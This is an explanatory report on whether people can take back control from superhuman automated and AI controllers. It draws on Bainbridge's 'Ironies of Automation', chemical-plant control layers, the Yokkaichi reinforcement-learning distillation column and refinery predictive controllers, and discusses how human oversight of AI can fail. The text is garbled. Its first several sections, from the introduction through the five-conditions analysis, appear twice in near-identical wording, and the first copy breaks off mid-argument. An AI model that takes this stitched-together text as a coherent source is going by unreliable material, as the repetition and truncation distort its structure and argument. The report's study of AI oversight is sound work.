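# Human fallback from superhuman AI systems: evidence from plants, games, markets and law

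## What it means to keep a human in reserve

Human fallback means that people stop an automatic system, take over its work, or both, when it fails or they no longer trust it. Process plants and airliners have depended on it for decades, and governments now want it for artificial intelligence. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for such an agreement, the first of which is that AI does what people want, "and we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Andrew Charlton, an Australian minister, told an AI safety forum in Sydney that the field's defining question is whether humans remain in control of what AI does.

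NIST, which sets technical standards for the US government, recommends in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that computers running physical equipment be able to step down from full automation in stages. The first stage is an emergency mode in which operators do more, and the next is "manual operation" with no automation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies gave similar advice about AI in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They say owners of critical infrastructure should make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control.

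This report examines the claim that keeping a person in reserve makes a powerful automatic system safe. Official advice relies on a similar claim, but the same agencies also give reasons to doubt it. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need when it fails, and that where AI acts directly on equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them. NIST acknowledges that people may be unable to meet the timing requirements of some control tasks.

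### Stopping, holding and running

Stepping in can mean any of three jobs. Stopping means bringing the system to a safe state, in which people can leave it without harm for as long as they need. Holding means keeping the system roughly where it is while someone works out what has gone wrong. Running means doing the machine's work by hand, perhaps for weeks, and still producing something useful.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used the example of an aircraft in flight to distinguish stopping a system from holding it steady. Nobody can switch the aircraft off while they think, so someone or something has to keep it stable until it lands.

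The jobs require very different things. Stopping may take one button and almost no understanding, provided that a safe state exists and getting to it is harmless. Two refinery accidents, discussed in a later section, show that getting there can be the dangerous part. Holding requires a feel for how the system responds, and the person needs it immediately. Running requires all of that, plus a workable method and enough people to fill the shifts. A promise that humans can always stop a machine therefore guarantees much less than a promise that they can do without it. If the machine purifies a city's water, a promise that humans can stop it may be worth little after the first day or so.

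### How people and machines share the control of a plant

Chemical plants are a good place to see these jobs separately, because engineers there build control systems in layers and have long experience of switching parts of them off.

The lowest layer consists of control loops, of which a plant has many. For example, a sensor measures the temperature in a reactor. A controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and moves a valve to bring the two together. The standard method corrects in proportion to the size of the error and how long it has lasted.

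The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have long used as a common test problem. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) uses a version of it to test an AI reasoning model as a supervisor. The plant has 41 measurements and 12 things to adjust (11 valves and the speed of a stirrer). The basic controllers recompute their settings every 36 seconds, so a person who copied them literally would have to work out 1,200 settings an hour. No sensible operator would work like that, but the figure gives some idea of what "no automation" would involve at even this small plant.

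Plants have further layers of control above the basic loops. *Understand Advanced Process Control*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), explains that each basic controller handles one variable, while the next layer accounts for how a set of variables affects the performance of a whole unit. A further layer coordinates the units, because running each at its own optimum does not necessarily maximize the plant's profit. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes the same hierarchy, with each layer working on its own timescale. The top layer picks the most economical operating point, and the layers below steer the process toward it.

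An optimizer is the software that does the picking. It keeps adjusting a system to maximize a stated goal, such as yield or energy saving, within limits. Himmel and colleagues point out that machine learning can support or replace each of these parts, including the controllers and the mathematical model of the plant that some controllers use. A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation rather than from rules written by engineers.

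In chemical plants and refineries, operators no longer control the process directly, as *Bio-inspired metaheuristic optimization for hierarchical architecture design of industrial control systems* (2026) notes in passing. They supervise it from a control room and issue commands following the plant's written procedures. Screens show the state of the process and let operators change set points.

Manual control therefore comes in degrees. An operator can disconnect the optimizer and leave everything below it working, or take over a single loop. Such small steps are ordinary. The Tennessee Eastman study starts every supervised run with its more advanced loops off, on the grounds that real plants often leave such loops in manual and that their composition analysers are frequently out of service. The best evidence from the plant in favour of human fallback is that operators often turn off the upper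 layers without serious consequences, because the lower layers keep working.

A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that shuts the plant down at fixed limits, whatever the main controller does. In the Tennessee Eastman simulation, similar limits halt the plant if the reactor passes 175 °C or 3,000 kilopascals (about thirty atmospheres), or if certain vessels hold too much or too little liquid. NIST notes that engineers traditionally kept the safety system physically apart from the main control system, though some newer designs let the two communicate. *Engineering 101*, an introduction to the subject by the engineering consultancy E2G, points out that if the two systems share a sensor or a valve, one fault can disable both.

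On this description, much of a plant's protection comes from one machine backing up another. The safety system stops the process without waiting for a person, but it does not run the process or hold it at a useful level. If the plant loses its upper layers, only the basic controllers and people can do those jobs.

### Bainbridge's argument

Investigators found that operator errors helped cause the serious accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. Barry Strauch writes in a 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, that managers, designers and regulators then called for taking human operators out of such systems, and that Bainbridge was among those who explained why this would make matters worse. Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited her paper by November 2016, and judged the problems it described still unresolved.

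Bainbridge argues that a designer who automates everything possible leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator must watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Takeover, the moment and process in which a person assumes control from a machine, is the harder task to keep people prepared for.

Manual skill fades without practice. Experienced operators can move a process from one level to another smoothly, with very few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot, correct and overshoot again. The experienced operators have a sense of timing and of how hard to push, and this is what they lose when they stop practising. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may therefore be a beginner again on the day of the takeover. Beginners also have trouble reading the instruments, because a swinging dial might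 be due to a fault in the plant or to their own clumsy correction a minute ago. By the time an operator takes over, something is probably already wrong with the process, so the job takes more skill than usual.

Knowledge of the process also fades without use, because people retrieve most easily what they use often. They acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting on the process and seeing whether the action worked, so classroom teaching without practice leaves little behind. Bainbridge observed that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day, and that the plants depended on skills later operators could not be expected to have. The usual term is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of use after a machine has taken over the task. The term fits the first generation of operators well, but not the second, who never learned the skill.

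An operator in control of a process also has a current mental picture of it, made up of predictions and partly made decisions rather than remembered readings. This picture takes time to build, and operators of manual plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to form it. A supervisor who lacks it and must act at once will act on very little information.

Bainbridge thought the supervisor could not avoid this by paying attention. She cited vigilance experiments since the 1940s, which had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. So an alarm has to monitor the source, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

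Last, she argued that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task". If engineers can specify the decisions fully, a computer makes them faster than a person and weighs more variables, so no person can verify them in real time. The supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the supervisor is checking it with the same judgement they decided not to rely on.

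That conclusion is a little too strong. Checking a result is often easier than producing it, and an operator who could never have found the best temperature can still see that the product is off-specification or that a tank is about to overflow. The argument does hold for faults that don't affect the results until late, and Bainbridge gives a reason to expect such faults under automatic control. A controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak or a failing pump also hides it. The readings stay normal until the controller can no longer compensate, and by then the problem may be beyond control.

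The rest of the chain is reasoning from other people's studies and includes few numbers. She reports the figure of fifteen to thirty minutes for manual operators in general, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a constant for every kind of system. Later experiments have measured some of these effects directly.

### Her remedies

Bainbridge proposed remedies, which depend mostly on how fast things go wrong and how much it costs to stop the process.

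She would automate shutdown where it is simple and cheap. People can shut down the process themselves if they can leave it alone for several minutes while they think. Failures that develop within seconds, such as those in a pressurized water reactor, require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Later discussions tend to leave out this last option, even though it is the only one that works when the others fail.

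Some failures in between are still fast, but operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic. Operators need to practise often on a realistic simulator, and their trainers need to know every category of failure that might occur. If a response requires more separate actions than a person can perform in the time available, the machine should perform some of them.

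To keep skills alive, she suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. She expected some readers to find this laughable, and told them to pay for simulators instead. Operators may be keener on the idea, since at one automated plant she knew of, they switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She also noted that simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults. Trainers can teach general ways of tackling unfamiliar problems, but they cannot teach properties of the plant that they do not know about. She argued that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience on the job.

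Another of her remedies applies directly to AI. If people are to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them using methods and criteria, and at a pace, that people can follow, "even when this may not be the most efficient method technically".

### What a superhuman optimizer adds

The operators in Bainbridge's paper had lost touch with a process that somebody once knew how to run, and practice could at least partly restore their skill. A superhuman optimizer can add a second problem by changing the process into one that nobody has ever known how to run.

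Every plant has an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which engineers know it to be safe and operators know how to run it. The safe range can be larger than the familiar one, because a safety system's fixed limits mark out a large region and people have only ever operated in parts of it. Suppose that each of the 12 adjustable inputs in the Tennessee Eastman process had only three settings: low, middle and high. There would be 531,441 combinations, and trying each for one hour would take about sixty years. Most would trip the safety limits or make no saleable product. But an optimizer can search the rest in simulation, and its owners have installed it to find operating points that the staff have not found. If it succeeds, the plant may settle into a state that breaks no limit but that no person has ever run, and even operators whose skills had not declined would have learned them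 in other conditions.

Some superhuman controllers leave operators with a familiar plant when they fail. For example, a controller may be superhuman only because it holds a familiar temperature more steadily than people can. Bainbridge's original argument already covers this case.

Layered control also makes the problem less severe. When operators disconnect an optimizer, the basic controllers can keep holding its last set points, so for a while nobody has to run the plant. This works if the plant was stable at those set points. If the optimizer was making frequent small corrections to keep the plant close to a limit, frozen set points may let it drift past that limit. Operators could instead return to settings they know, but they would have to bring the plant there from an unfamiliar state, which they have probably never done either.

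Practice also helps less than it did, since half an hour of hand control per shift is of little use if the operators first move the plant back to the conditions they prefer. A simulator could let them practice under the conditions the optimizer chooses, provided its model is accurate there. Himmel and colleagues write that models derived from physics and chemistry can extrapolate well to new conditions, under suitable assumptions, but are often impractical to build for large plants with many connected processes. They add that models fitted to data are easier to get, but historical data often no longer match the plant, and collecting new data often means stopping production.

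The remaining remedy is to make the computer's decisions easy to follow. The simplest way is to confine the optimizer to conditions that operators have run and can run again. This works, but the owner gives up the difference between the best result under those conditions and the best result anywhere, which the owner can calculate. The restriction is clearly worth accepting if that difference is small, but if it is large, the owner loses most of the benefit the optimizer was bought to provide.

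### Five conditions

For people to stop a machine and take over its work, five things have to be true at once.

1. Someone notices in time to act. Bainbridge's half-hour of attention and her hidden faults both count against this, and so does a process that fails in seconds.
2. Stopping is safe. People can switch off the automatic system, and if need be the process itself, without causing harm.
3. Enough people are free. One supervisor may be plenty while the machine works and far too few when it does not, especially if several machines fail together.
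4. They have the skill and a current picture. These are the subjects of most of her paper.
5. The state they inherit is one they can run. A plant with a familiar process meets this almost by default, and a superhuman optimizer puts it in question.

A fallback plan can fail often even when each condition it depends on is likely to hold. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each of the five conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others. All five would then hold together only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the plan would fail about four times in ten. To bring the overall figure back to 90%, each condition would have to hold about 98% of the time. A plan that only requires stopping the system depends on just the first two conditions, so it would succeed 81% of the time under the same assumptions.

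The 59% figure assumes that the five conditions are independent, which is probably false. If each still has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 50%, if no two ever fail on the same occasion, to 90%, if they always fail together. Some of the failures share causes. Years of trouble-free operation wear down both attention and skill, and a cut in staff leaves fewer people free and gives each of them less practice. Shared causes make the failures overlap, which raises the figure above 59%.

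A different error pushes the other way, and it seems to me the more serious one in practice.

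## What it means to keep a human in reserve

Human fallback is an arrangement in which people stop an automatic system, take over its work, or both, when it fails or they no longer trust it. Process plants and airliners have depended on it for decades, and governments now want it for artificial intelligence. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for such an agreement, the first of which is that AI does what people want, "and we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Andrew Charlton, an Australian minister, has told an AI safety forum in Sydney that the field's defining question is whether humans remain in control of what AI does.

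The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the computers that run physical equipment. It recommends that these systems be able to step down from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and from there to "manual operation" with no automation. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, similarly advises owners of critical infrastructure to make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control.

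This report examines whether keeping a person in reserve makes a powerful automatic system safe. Official advice relies on a similar assumption, but the agencies that give it also give reasons to doubt it. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need when it fails, and that where AI acts directly on equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them. NIST acknowledges that people may be unable to meet the timing requirements of some control tasks.

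### Stopping, holding and running

Stepping in can mean any of three jobs. Stopping means bringing the system to a safe state, where people can leave it without harm for as long as they need. Holding means keeping the system roughly steady while someone works out what has gone wrong. Running means doing the machine's work by hand, perhaps for weeks, and still producing something useful.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, distinguished between stopping a system and holding it stable, using the example of an aircraft in the air. Nobody can switch it off while they decide what to do, so a person or a machine has to keep it stable until it lands.

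The jobs require very different things of the person. Stopping may take one button and almost no understanding, provided that a safe state exists and the route to it is harmless. Two refinery accidents, discussed in a later section, show that the route can be the dangerous part. Holding requires a feel for how the system responds, which the person must have from the start. Running requires all of that, plus a workable method and enough colleagues to fill the shifts. Promising that humans can always stop a machine is therefore promising much less than that they can do without it. If the machine purifies a city's water, being able to stop it may be of little use after the first day or so.

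### How people and machines share the control of a plant

These jobs are easy to distinguish in chemical plants because engineers there build the control system in layers and are used to switching off parts of it.

The lowest layer consists of a plant's many control loops. A sensor measures, say, the temperature in a reactor. A controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and moves a valve to bring the two together. The standard method corrects in proportion to the error's size and duration.

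The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have long used as a test problem. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) uses a version of it to test an AI reasoning model as a supervisor. The plant has 41 measurements and 12 things to adjust (11 valves and the speed of a stirrer). The basic controllers recompute their settings every 36 seconds, or 100 times an hour, so a person who did the same by hand would have to work out 1,200 settings an hour. No sensible operator would work that way, but the figure gives some idea of what running the plant without automation would involve.

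*Understand Advanced Process Control*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), explains that each basic controller handles one variable, while the next layer considers how several variables affect the performance of a whole unit. A further layer coordinates the units, since running each one at its own best point does not necessarily make the most money for the plant. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar hierarchy, with each layer working on its own timescale. The top layer picks the economically best operating point, and the layers below move the process toward it.

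An optimizer is software that keeps adjusting a system to maximize a stated goal, such as yield or energy saving, within limits. Himmel and colleagues point out that machine learning can support or replace both the controllers and the mathematical model of the plant that some controllers use. A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation rather than from rules that engineers wrote.

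In chemical plants and refineries, operators typically no longer control the process directly, as *Bio-inspired metaheuristic optimization for hierarchical architecture design of industrial control systems* (2026) notes in passing. They supervise it from a control room and issue commands according to the plant's written procedures. Screens show them the state of the process and let them change set points.

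"Manual" therefore comes in degrees. An operator can disconnect the optimizer and leave everything below it working, or take over a single loop. The Tennessee Eastman study starts every supervised run with its more advanced loops off. Its stated reasons are that real plants often leave such loops in manual and that the plants' composition analysers are frequently out of service. This counts in favour of human fallback, because operators routinely do without some of the upper layers while the lower layers keep the plant running.

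The safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that shuts the plant down at fixed limits, whatever the main controller does. In the Tennessee Eastman simulation, similar limits halt the plant if the reactor's temperature exceeds 175 °C, its pressure exceeds 3,000 kilopascals (about thirty atmospheres), or the liquid level in certain vessels goes out of bounds. NIST notes that engineers traditionally kept the safety system physically separate from the control system, though some newer designs let the two communicate. E2G's *Engineering 101*, an engineering consultancy's introduction to the subject, points out that if the two systems share a sensor or a valve, one fault can disable both.

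On this description, much of a plant's protection comes from machines that back up other machines. The safety system stops the process automatically, but it does not run the process or hold it at a useful level. Without its upper layers, a plant has only the basic controllers and the people to do those jobs.

### Bainbridge's argument

Investigators found that operator errors helped cause the serious accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to Barry Strauch's 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, managers, designers and regulators then called for removing human operators from such systems, and Bainbridge was among those who explained why this would make matters worse. Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited her five-page paper by November 2016, and judged the problems it described still unresolved.

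Bainbridge observes that a designer automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not think how to automate. In practice, the operator must watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Her argument begins with this takeover, the moment and process in which a person takes control of something a machine was running.

Manual skill fades without practice. When experienced operators move a process from one level to another, they make very few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new value. Inexperienced operators overshoot, correct and overshoot again because they lack a sense of timing and of how hard to push. Experts can lose that sense too, so after years of watching a screen they may perform like beginners when they have to take over. They may also have trouble interpreting the instruments, because a swinging dial could be the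 result of a fault in the plant or of their own clumsy correction a minute earlier. By the time they take over, something is probably already wrong with the process, so the job requires more skill than usual.

Knowledge of the process also declines, but for a different reason. People recall more easily what they use often. They also acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting on the process and seeing whether the action worked, and classroom teaching without practice leaves little behind. Bainbridge pointed out that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day, and that the plants depended on skills nobody could expect later operators to have. The usual term is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of use after a machine has taken over the task. It fits the first generation of operators well but not the second, who never had the skill.

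An operator in control of a process also keeps a mental picture of its current state. This picture is made up of predictions and decisions about the process, not remembered readings, and it takes time to build. Operators of manual plants might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to form it. A supervisor who must act at once without this picture will act on very little information.

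Bainbridge thought the supervisor could not avoid this by paying attention. She cited vigilance studies, which had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. So an alarm has to monitor the source, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

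The last step in her argument is that if engineers can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster than a person and weighs more variables, so no person can verify them in real time. The supervisor can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, they are relying on that same judgement to check it. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

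That conclusion is a little too strong, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. An operator who could never have found the best temperature can still see that the product is off-specification or that a tank is about to overflow. The argument does hold for faults that show in the results only late, and Bainbridge explains how automatic control causes this delay. A controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak or a failing pump also hides it. The readings stay normal until the controller can correct no further, and by then the fault may be beyond control.

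Much of the chain is inferred from other people's studies, with few numbers. She reports the figure of fifteen to thirty minutes for manual operators in general, and it can't be assumed to hold for every kind of system. Later experiments have measured some of these effects directly.

### Her remedies

Bainbridge did propose remedies, which depend mostly on how fast a failure develops and how much it costs to stop the process.

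Where shutdown is simple and cheap, she would make it automatic. If people can leave the process alone for several minutes while they think, they can shut it down themselves. Failures that develop within seconds, such as those in a pressurized water reactor, require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues that they should not build the process. Strauch omits this last recommendation when summarizing her paper.

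Some failures fall between these extremes. They are fast, but operators can still gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them. Operators have to practise often on a realistic simulator, and their trainers have to know every category of failure that might occur. If a response needs more separate actions than a person can perform in the time available, the machine should perform some of them.

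She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift to keep up their skills. She expected some readers to find this laughable, and told them to provide simulators instead. Operators may be keener on manual control. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She also noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Trainers can teach general ways of tackling unfamiliar problems, but not properties of the plant they do not know about. On her account, the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience from the job.

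Another of her remedies applies directly to AI. If people are to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and criteria they can understand and work at a pace they can follow, "even when this may not be the most efficient method technically".

### What a superhuman optimizer adds

The operators in Bainbridge's paper had lost touch with a process that somebody once knew how to run. Their problem was mostly a loss of skill, which practice can at least partly fix. A superhuman optimizer can also change the process into one that nobody has ever known how to run.

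Every plant has an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which engineers know it to be safe and operators know how to run it. The fixed limits of a safety system allow a large range of conditions, and people have only ever run the plant in parts of it. Suppose that each of the 12 adjustable inputs in the Tennessee Eastman process had only three settings: low, middle and high. There would be 531,441 combinations, and trying each for one hour would take about sixty years. Most would presumably trip the safety limits or make no saleable product. But an optimizer can search the rest in simulation, and the plant's owners may have installed it to find operating points that the staff have not found. If it succeeds, the plant may settle into a state that breaks no limit but that no person has ever run. Even operators who had lost none of their skill would have learned it under different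 conditions.

A controller that only holds a familiar temperature more steadily than people can is superhuman, but it does not do this. When it fails, people take over a plant they already know. Bainbridge's original argument covers that case as it stands.

Layered control also makes the problem less severe. When operators disconnect an optimizer, the basic controllers can keep holding the last set points it chose, so nobody has to take over immediately. This works if the plant was stable at those set points. If the optimizer was making frequent small corrections to keep the plant close to a limit, frozen set points may let it drift past that limit. Operators could instead return to settings they know, but they would have to move the plant there from an unfamiliar state, which they have probably never done.

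Practice also helps less than it did. Half an hour of manual control per shift is of little use if the operators first return the plant to the conditions they prefer. A simulator could let them practice in the conditions the optimizer chooses, if its model is accurate there. According to Himmel and colleagues, models derived from physics and chemistry can extrapolate well to new conditions under suitable assumptions, but they are impractical to build for large plants with many connected processes. They add that models fitted to data take less expert effort, but historical data may no longer match the plant, and collecting new data often means stopping production.

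The remaining remedy is to make the computer's decisions easy to follow. The simplest way is to confine the optimizer to conditions that operators have run and can run again. The owner can at least estimate the resulting loss in performance, which is the difference between the best result within those conditions and the best result anywhere. The owner should accept the restriction if this loss is small, but if it is large, the restriction removes most of the benefit of buying the optimizer.

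### Five conditions

For people to stop a machine and take over its work, five things have to be true at once.

1. Someone notices in time to act. Bainbridge's half-hour of attention and her hidden faults both count against this, and so does a process that fails in seconds.
2. Stopping is safe. People can switch off the automatic system, and if need be the process itself, without causing harm.
3. Enough people are free. One supervisor may be plenty while the machine works and far too few when it does not, especially if several machines fail together.
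4. They have the skill and a current picture. Most of Bainbridge's argument about takeover concerns this condition.
5. The state they inherit is one they can run. A plant that has stayed within familiar conditions meets this almost by default, and a superhuman optimizer puts it in question.

A fallback plan can fail often even when each of the five conditions it depends on usually holds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the others. All five would then hold about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the plan would fail about four times in ten. For the plan to succeed 90% of the time, each condition would have to hold about 98% of the time. A plan that needs only a stop depends on just the first two conditions, so it would succeed 81% of the time if each held 90% of the time.

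The 59% figure assumes that the five conditions fail independently, which is probably false. If each condition still has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 50%, if no two ever fail on the same occasion, to 90%, if they always fail together. Some of the failures share causes, which makes them overlap and pushes the figure above 59%. Years of trouble-free operation wear down both attention and skill, and a cut in staff can leave fewer people free and nobody with time to practise.

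Using everyday figures also makes the estimate too high because the 90% has to describe the occasions when people need to take over, which are not ordinary days. An operator may have a good picture of the plant on nine days in ten but a poor one on the day a sensor fails, because the picture came from that sensor. If such a fault cuts the fourth and fifth conditions to 50% each and leaves the other three at 90%, the chance of a successful takeover is about 18%.

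## A chemical plant run by a learned controller: the Yokkaichi distillation column

A learned controller has run part of a chemical plant at Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022, so the five conditions can be checked against a real process. It controls a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The column belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was JSR Corporation's elastomers business until April 2022. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, supplied the AI.

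Butadiene is hard to purify because it comes mixed with substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level, or quality suffers. The column also needs heat, and the plant saves money by using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Rain or snow can upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, neither the basic control loops nor the plant's advanced process control could manage the two valves involved, so operators set them by hand. They did this about every 15 minutes, as Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials recalled in a talk covered in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026).

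ENEOS chose the column for this reason. Sakura said the company did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked well. The AI therefore took over from people. If someone switches it off, people have to control the valves again, because no older automatic controller can do the job.

### From the simulator to direct control

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually learns which actions score well. FKDPP learned in a simulator that the project team built to behave like the column.

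Engineers then checked the trained controller against past operating data, including what it did when problems occurred, and against live data from the plant. They also checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, the team retrained it.

For the next six months the AI only gave advice. Operators reviewed its settings and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. Sakura presented this stage as a way to reduce risk and build trust, but it probably also helped prepare operators to take over from the AI. They spent half a year running the column by hand in the conditions the AI recommended, practice that operators of an optimized plant normally lack.

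The AI took direct control on 17 January 2022 and kept it for 35 days. Operators would otherwise have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Control Global reports no manual takeover and no off-specification product during the 35 days. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial resumed and ran for about a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023. Sakura said that by 2026 it had worked for more than four years without problems related to the model.

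The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam. Yokogawa (2023) explains in a footnote that this is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the plant's total steam use.

All of this comes from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa also sponsored the Control Global article. Japan's industry ministry, METI, subsidized the project and includes it in a collection of cases, but it based the collection on interviews with the companies. The accounts also differ on one detail. In 2023 Yokogawa reported that the same model could stay in use after the 2022 shutdown, but in its later customer story it described a new, more stable version starting that April. None of this is a reason to doubt that the column runs well, but the public might not have heard about an awkward takeover, if there ever was one.

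### The phone calls

During the 35 days, operators called one member of the plant's staff several times to ask if it was all right to stop the AI. He told Yokogawa that they were nervous because it could "do things with the valves that they had not thought of", but that they now feel comfortable with it. Nobody took over, so the AI presumably stayed on after each call.

The calls are good evidence that people were paying attention, at least in the first weeks. They also show that operators who were free to stop the AI preferred to ask first. Asking first does little harm on a column where people used to act every 15 minutes, but in a faster process a phone call could use up all the time available. It is less clear whether the operators could tell a clever move from a dangerous one. As far as anyone has reported, every move that worried them was harmless, so calling taught them to leave the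 AI alone, which was right for those 35 days but would be wrong if the AI made a real mistake.

Staff also said that if things went wrong they could "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation" (the DCS, or distributed control system, is the plant's main control computer), and that "a human cannot operate two valves at the same time". These remarks are hard to reconcile, because in normal operation a person looked after both of this column's valves. The most likely explanation is that operators used to adjust one valve and then the other, while the AI moves them together. If so, people can take over the column again, but they will use more steam and do more work, and the level will probably be less steady.

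No published result confirms this, because a test in which nobody took over doesn't show how well people take over. It does give some evidence of how often they might need to. If such needs arise at random and at a constant rate, 35 days without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about once in 12 days. Four years without one would rule out rates higher than about once in 16 months. The evidence that the controller is reliable is therefore much better than it was in 2022, but the evidence about takeover has not improved, because trouble-free years give the staff less chance to take over.

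By the time of the interviews, the staff planned a different fallback for some faults. They were building a new model, and if it did not work they would return to the current one, whose reliability they put at 100%. This plan is sensible for a bad software update, but it would not help with a failed sensor or a change in the column that neither model could handle.

### Why people could probably take this column back

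Even without a test, there are good reasons to think that fallback would have worked at Yokkaichi in 2022. The staff had done the job by hand for years. It involved one column and two valves, and a person who adjusts them every 15 minutes has time to think between moves. Fixed rules limited what the AI could do, and the plant's alarms and interlocks (devices that block an action unless certain conditions hold) stayed in service and did not depend on the AI. As Sakura put it, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The AI kept the liquid within 5% of the target level, so anyone taking over would find the column close to where operators wanted it, although the valves might be in unfamiliar positions.

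The last of these reasons is getting weaker. Masataka Masutani, who was in charge of production technology at JSR and then at ENEOS Materials, said the industry was interested in such systems partly because experienced staff were ageing and there was a lack of people to replace them. He mentioned their retirement again in 2023. Someone who joined the team that year may never have run the column by hand for a whole shift.

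A shift could also have too few people to take over if the AI controlled more processes. Staff told Yokogawa that they would like to apply the AI to the polymerization plant downstream. One shift can probably take back control of two valves, but a fault in a shared network or sensor system could leave it with several processes to run at once.

### Refinery controllers that work at the limits

Since the 1980s, refineries have had controllers that outperform their operators. These model predictive controllers rely on a mathematical model, supplied by engineers, of how each valve affects each temperature, pressure and flow, rather than learning by trial and error. Every minute or so, an optimizer calculates the most profitable steady state within all the limits, and a second program plans a smooth route to it. *Multivariable Process Matrix Display and Methods Regarding Same*, a patent application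 from 2001, gives the example of a controller that plans 60 to 120 moves ahead, carries out one of them, discards the rest and starts again.

Such a controller pushes the plant against several limits at once because profit is usually modeled as a weighted sum of the inputs, which is highest at a corner, where limits meet. Suppose a plant earns $3 on each tonne of feed A and $2 on each tonne of feed B. Its furnace can heat 10 tonnes an hour, and its pump for A can deliver 6. The best plan is 6 tonnes of A and 4 of B, which earns $26 an hour and fully uses both the furnace and the pump. A cautious operator who kept a tenth of each capacity in reserve would run 5.4 tonnes of A and 3.6 of B, and earn $23.40. If the furnace then lost 5% of its capacity, it could still heat the operator's 9 tonnes an hour but not the optimizer's 10.

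Real plants have many more limits. The controller on one unit of the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia has 44 inputs and has to keep 64 variables within bounds, according to *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, by Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues. They write that a person finds it very difficult to run a plant at five or ten limits at once, and that operators normally keep a larger safety margin.

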